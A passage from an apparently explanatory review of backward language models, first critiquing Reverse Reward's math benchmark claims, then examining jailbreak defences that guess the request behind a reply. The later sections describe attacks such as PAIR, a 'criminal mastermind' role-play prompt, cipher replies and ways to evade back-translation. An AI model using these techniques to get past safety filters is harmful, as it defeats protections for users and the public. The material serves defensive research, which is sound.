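| DeepSeekMath, greedy | 42.0 | 81.8 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeekMath, random | 40.7 | 81.1 | 9.0 | 18.6 |
| DeepSeekMath, Reverse Reward | 43.6 | 84.1 | 13.3 | 27.5 |
| QwenMath, greedy | 78.0 | 95.6 | 16.7 | 55.0 |
| QwenMath, random | 73.9 | 94.7 | 11.3 | 48.3 |
| QwenMath, Reverse Reward | 80.8 | 96.1 | 23.3 | 57.5 |
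| OpenMath2, greedy | 64.0 | 89.8 | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| OpenMath2, random | 56.2 | 87.1 | 10.0 | 24.8 |
| OpenMath2, Reverse Reward | 65.0 | 91.0 | 16.7 | 40.0 |

The results table lists 64 candidates per problem, but the paper's appendix gives four. The random scores fit 64 better. The AMC percentages imply 40 problems, so with four candidates each, the average score would be a multiple of 0.625%, which the reported 18.6% is not.

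Reverse Reward beat a random candidate in all 12 comparisons. It beat greedy decoding in 11 and tied it in the other. The combined score therefore carries some information about which solutions are correct.

The most striking gains come from benchmarks with very few problems. AIME 2024 has 30, so QwenMath's rise from 16.7% to 23.3% means seven correct solutions instead of five, and the higher score has a standard error of about eight points. DeepSeekMath's rise from 12.5% to 27.5% on AMC means 11 correct solutions instead of five, but the baseline was its greedy solutions, which were unusually poor on that benchmark. Compared with a random candidate, the gain is nine points, or between three and four problems. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the gains over greedy decoding were between 1.0 and 2.8 points.

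It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the backward model. The combined score includes the forward model's own probability, and the table has no row for choosing by that probability alone.

Majority voting is missing too. It picks the most common final answer among the candidates and needs no second model. It can succeed even when most candidates are wrong, as long as the wrong answers differ from one another. A backward model would have to beat it to justify the extra computation of running every candidate through a model with 7 billion parameters.

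Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare Reverse Reward with trained verifiers, models that learn to recognise correct solutions from labelled examples. They argue that the comparison is difficult because their method needs no such labels. But LEDOM learned from 100,000 worked solutions before it scored anything, so the difference in supervision is smaller than they suggest.

All three forward models date from 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Current models solve far harder problems, and their remaining mistakes may be different. The experiment doesn't show whether LEDOM could help find those mistakes.

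### Checking each step

Reverse Reward can also guide a solution while the forward model is still writing it. In this version, the search keeps four partial solutions. The forward model proposes three next steps for each, and the search keeps the four of the resulting 12 that score best.

Yin and colleagues tested this search only with OpenMath2. The search solved slightly more problems than choosing among complete solutions on MATH-500 (65.4%), GSM8K (91.8%) and AMC (42.5%). On AIME it solved two problems, while greedy decoding solved three and choosing among complete solutions solved five. They suggest that the search discards good solutions too early when a problem needs many steps. Reverse scoring may make this worse, because an early step often uses only part of the question, which makes the rest of the question hard to predict from that step.

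They also describe this search as more efficient because it scores only four partial solutions per step. But their algorithm scores every proposed step, which takes three evaluations for the first step, nine for the second and 12 for each later one. A solution with eight steps could therefore need 84 evaluations, more than the 64 needed to score complete solutions.

### What the proof assumes

Yin and colleagues say they prove that the combined score penalises hallucinated solutions. The proposition compares a correct answer y* with a wrong answer y′ and makes two assumptions:

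- The forward model gives both answers about the same probability.
- The backward model gives the question a lower probability after the wrong answer: P(x | y′) < P(x | y*).

In the proposition, the correct answer has the higher combined score because the forward terms are equal and its reverse term is larger. (If the forward terms are only approximately equal, λ must also be large enough for the reverse term to outweigh their difference.) The proposition doesn't show that wrong answers make the question less probable, which is what we would need to know.

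By Bayes' rule, if both models are perfect and the two answers are equally probable given the question, P(x | y′) is lower than P(x | y*) exactly when P(y′) is higher than P(y*). The second assumption then requires the wrong answer to be the more common text. This is plausible for vague answers and popular misconceptions, but less so for a slip in arithmetic, since "17 × 23 = 381" is presumably rarer than "17 × 23 = 391". If the forward model assigned both the same probability, the combined score would then favour the wrong one.

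The assumption has little empirical support. Yin and colleagues say that wrong candidates consistently get lower reverse scores, but they cite only one problem as an example. In it, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. After 40% of the download, a restart takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. The forward model's top-ranked solution leaves out the need to begin again and gives 140 minutes. Reverse Reward picks a solution that gives the correct answer, 160 minutes.

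The chosen solution makes the question easy to predict because it contains the words "Carla has to restart the download from the beginning", which come almost directly from the question. A solution that repeated those words but added 40, 20 and 100 incorrectly would probably get nearly the same reverse score. The example shows that reverse scoring can detect when a solution ignores part of a problem, but not that it can check the arithmetic. The multiplication experiment by Zhang and colleagues also gives reason to doubt that it can, since their backward model often treated a nearly correct product as correct.

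A direct test would compare the reverse scores of correct and incorrect solutions that have similar forward probabilities. Separating solutions that leave out a condition from those with a calculation error would also help.

Yin and colleagues also argue from entropy. When answers are more variable than questions, the question is less uncertain given the answer than the answer is given the question, and they conclude that reverse scoring better separates right answers from wrong ones. The premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If every candidate answer began by quoting the question in full, the question would have no uncertainty left, and all the candidates would get the same reverse score.

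### Guessing the request behind a harmful reply

A backward model can also generate questions instead of scoring them, which gives a way to detect jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request so that a chatbot answers it. The disguise may also fool a prompt filter, but the reply may reveal what the user wanted.

Yerram and colleagues added such a check to a filter based on GPT-3.5:

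1. The filter checks the user's prompt and blocks it if it looks harmful.
2. If the prompt passes, the chatbot writes a reply.
3. The Time-Reversed model generates several questions that could have led to the reply.
4. The same filter checks these questions. If it flags more than a set number, the system withholds the reply.

They tested this on harmful prompts that the filter had missed. One group came from 100 prompts that people had labelled for JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The filter missed 11 of the 43 harmful ones. The other group came from published attacks on the benchmark. GPT-4 judged 472 of the question-answer pairs harmful, and the filter had let 72 of the questions through. (The paper also gives this number as 68, but its percentages fit 72.)

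The test for false alarms used 49 ordinary safe questions and 48 safe ones that sound dangerous, such as a request for a political cartoon about gun violence. The table gives the results, in per cent, for models without instruction training.

| Model and number of flags allowed | Missed, labelled by people | Missed, published attacks | False alarms, dangerous-sounding | False alarms, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
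| Backward, 2 | 18.2 | 52.8 | 0 | 8 |
| Backward, 4 | 27.3 | 65.3 | 0 | 2 |
| Backward, 6 | 27.3 | 69.4 | 0 | 2 |
| Prompted forward, 2 | 0 | 36.1 | 17 | 2 |
| Prompted forward, 4 | 36.4 | 55.6 | 12 | 0 |
| Prompted forward, 6 | 45.5 | 70.8 | 6 | 0 |

The filter alone would miss all of these harmful prompts, because the researchers selected the ones it had missed. With four flags allowed, the backward model cut the share missed to 27.3% in the first group and 65.3% in the second, with one false alarm among the 49 ordinary questions. Over all the harmful prompts in each group, including those the filter had caught, the share missed falls from 25.6% to 7.0% in the first and from 15.3% to 10.0% in the second.

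The backward model does better only at some settings. With two flags allowed, the prompted forward model caught all 11 prompts in the first group and 46 of the 72 in the second, but it also flagged 17% of the dangerous-sounding safe questions. At settings chosen to keep false alarms low for both models, the backward model does somewhat better. The first group has only 11 prompts, so each one changes its result by nine percentage points.

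A simpler option is to have GPT-3.5 check the reply directly. On the 100 labelled prompts, this missed 32.6% of the harmful cases and gave false alarms on 15.8% of the safe ones. A GPT-4 filter that saw both prompt and reply missed no harmful cases but gave false alarms on 19.3% of the safe ones. The study doesn't report how many of the 72 successful attacks the GPT-3.5 reply filter would have caught, so it can't show whether guessing the question from the reply works better on those attacks than checking the reply directly.

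### The same defence with a forward model

In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024), Wang, Bai and colleagues had already published a similar defence that needs no backward model. They told an ordinary chat model to guess the request behind a chatbot's reply, and to give the most harmful one if several were possible. They then sent the guess to the chatbot. If the chatbot refused it, the system also refused the user's prompt.

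In one example, the attacker's prompt cast GPT-3.5 as a "criminal mastermind" planning a heist and told it how to begin its reply, and GPT-3.5 complied. The second model guessed from the reply that the request was "Steal from a high-value target". GPT-3.5 refused when given that request. The method works because the attacker writes the prompt but controls the guess only indirectly, and the guess usually lacks the framing that disguised the request.

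Wang and colleagues tested it on 50 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of successful defences against PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. In the "aware" rows, PAIR could try its prompts on the defended system.

| Target | Attack | No defence | Target rates its own reply | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | PAIR, unaware | 36 | 66 | 88 |
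| GPT-3.5 | PAIR, aware | 36 | 46 | 76 |
| Llama-2-13B | PAIR, unaware | 64 | 82 | 98 |
| Llama-2-13B | PAIR, aware | 64 | 68 | 94 |
| Vicuna-13B | PAIR, unaware | 8 | 32 | 94 |
| Vicuna-13B | PAIR, aware | 8 | 6 | 56 |

The definition of success is lenient. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 10, and any rating below 10 counted as a successful defence. The fall for Vicuna, from 94% to 56%, shows that an attacker who knows about the defence can often get around it. The attacker could, for example, have the target write its reply as if it were answering a harmless question, which would be a problem for a backward model too.

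The defence also works only if the target's safety training makes it refuse the plain version of the request. Wang and colleagues add that the defence may fail when an attack makes the target reply in a cipher.

Wrong guesses can block harmless requests. To block fewer of them, Wang and colleagues check how probable the original reply is given the guessed request, and ignore the guess if that probability is too low. On ordinary questions, Vicuna's average quality score was 6.80 out of 10 without the defence, 6.11 with the defence but no check, and 6.34 with the defence and the check.

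The defence roughly doubled Vicuna's average response time, from 42 to 87 seconds. Stopping the second reply after 20 tokens, by which point a refusal is usually clear, cut this to 50 seconds.

Changing which model guessed the request had little effect. With Vicuna as the target, defences succeeded 92% to 98% of the time whether GPT-3.5, Llama-2 or Vicuna made the guess. If three such different models do about equally well, a model trained backwards may have little room to improve on them, at least against these attacks.

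### Later tests of back-translation

Back-translation still works on newer models, but simpler methods often do as well or better. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it against seven attacks, each applied to 520 harmful requests. The table gives each method's average percentage of successful defences and how many safe prompts from the XSTest benchmark it wrongly refused.

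| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, defended | Mistral-7B, defended | Qwen2.5-7B, safe prompts refused | Mistral-7B, safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 85.5 | 75.1 | 37 | 57 |
| SafeProbing | 95.1 | 98.2 | 18 | 11 |

Without a defence, Qwen resisted 31.0% of the attacks and Mistral 12.3%. Having each model judge its own replies stopped 80.1% of the attacks on Qwen and 93.6% on Mistral, so back-translation did better than self-judgement on one model and much worse on the other. In the original study, self-judgement did far worse than back-translation, but Wang and colleagues noted that self-judgement needed more careful prompts and thresholds.

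Zhao and colleagues propose SafeProbing, which adds the words "Note that this is" at random points in the reply and measures the probability the model assigns to "illegal and unethical" as the continuation. Much like reverse scoring, it scores a fixed text after different replies, but the text is a warning instead of the user's question. The main version uses a small amount of extra training. Even without that training, and with one fixed threshold, SafeProbing beat back-translation on the three attacks used for this comparison, by 90.3% to 77.1% on Qwen and by 87.4% to 68.1% on Mistral.

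In *Prefix Probing*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) got less favourable results for back-translation. They tested how well several methods identify harmful prompts in five datasets, using the F1 score, which has a maximum of 100 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Across eight models, back-translation scored between 45.7 and 78.5, while asking the same model directly whether the prompt was harmful scored between 82.9 and 86.7.

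This comparison is somewhat unfair to back-translation, which Wang and colleagues designed to remove disguises from prompts. Four of the five datasets mainly contain ordinary prompts, which have no disguise to remove. The method also flags only prompts the target model would refuse, while a dataset may label a prompt harmful even if a chatbot can answer it safely. That could explain why some larger models scored lower, such as Qwen2.5, which scored 45.7 with 72 billion parameters and 63.2 with 7 billion.

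Neither of these later studies included a backward-trained model. The only direct comparison of backward models with prompted forward models for this purpose is still the one by Yerram and colleagues, which used 83 harmful prompts and a filter based on GPT-3.5.
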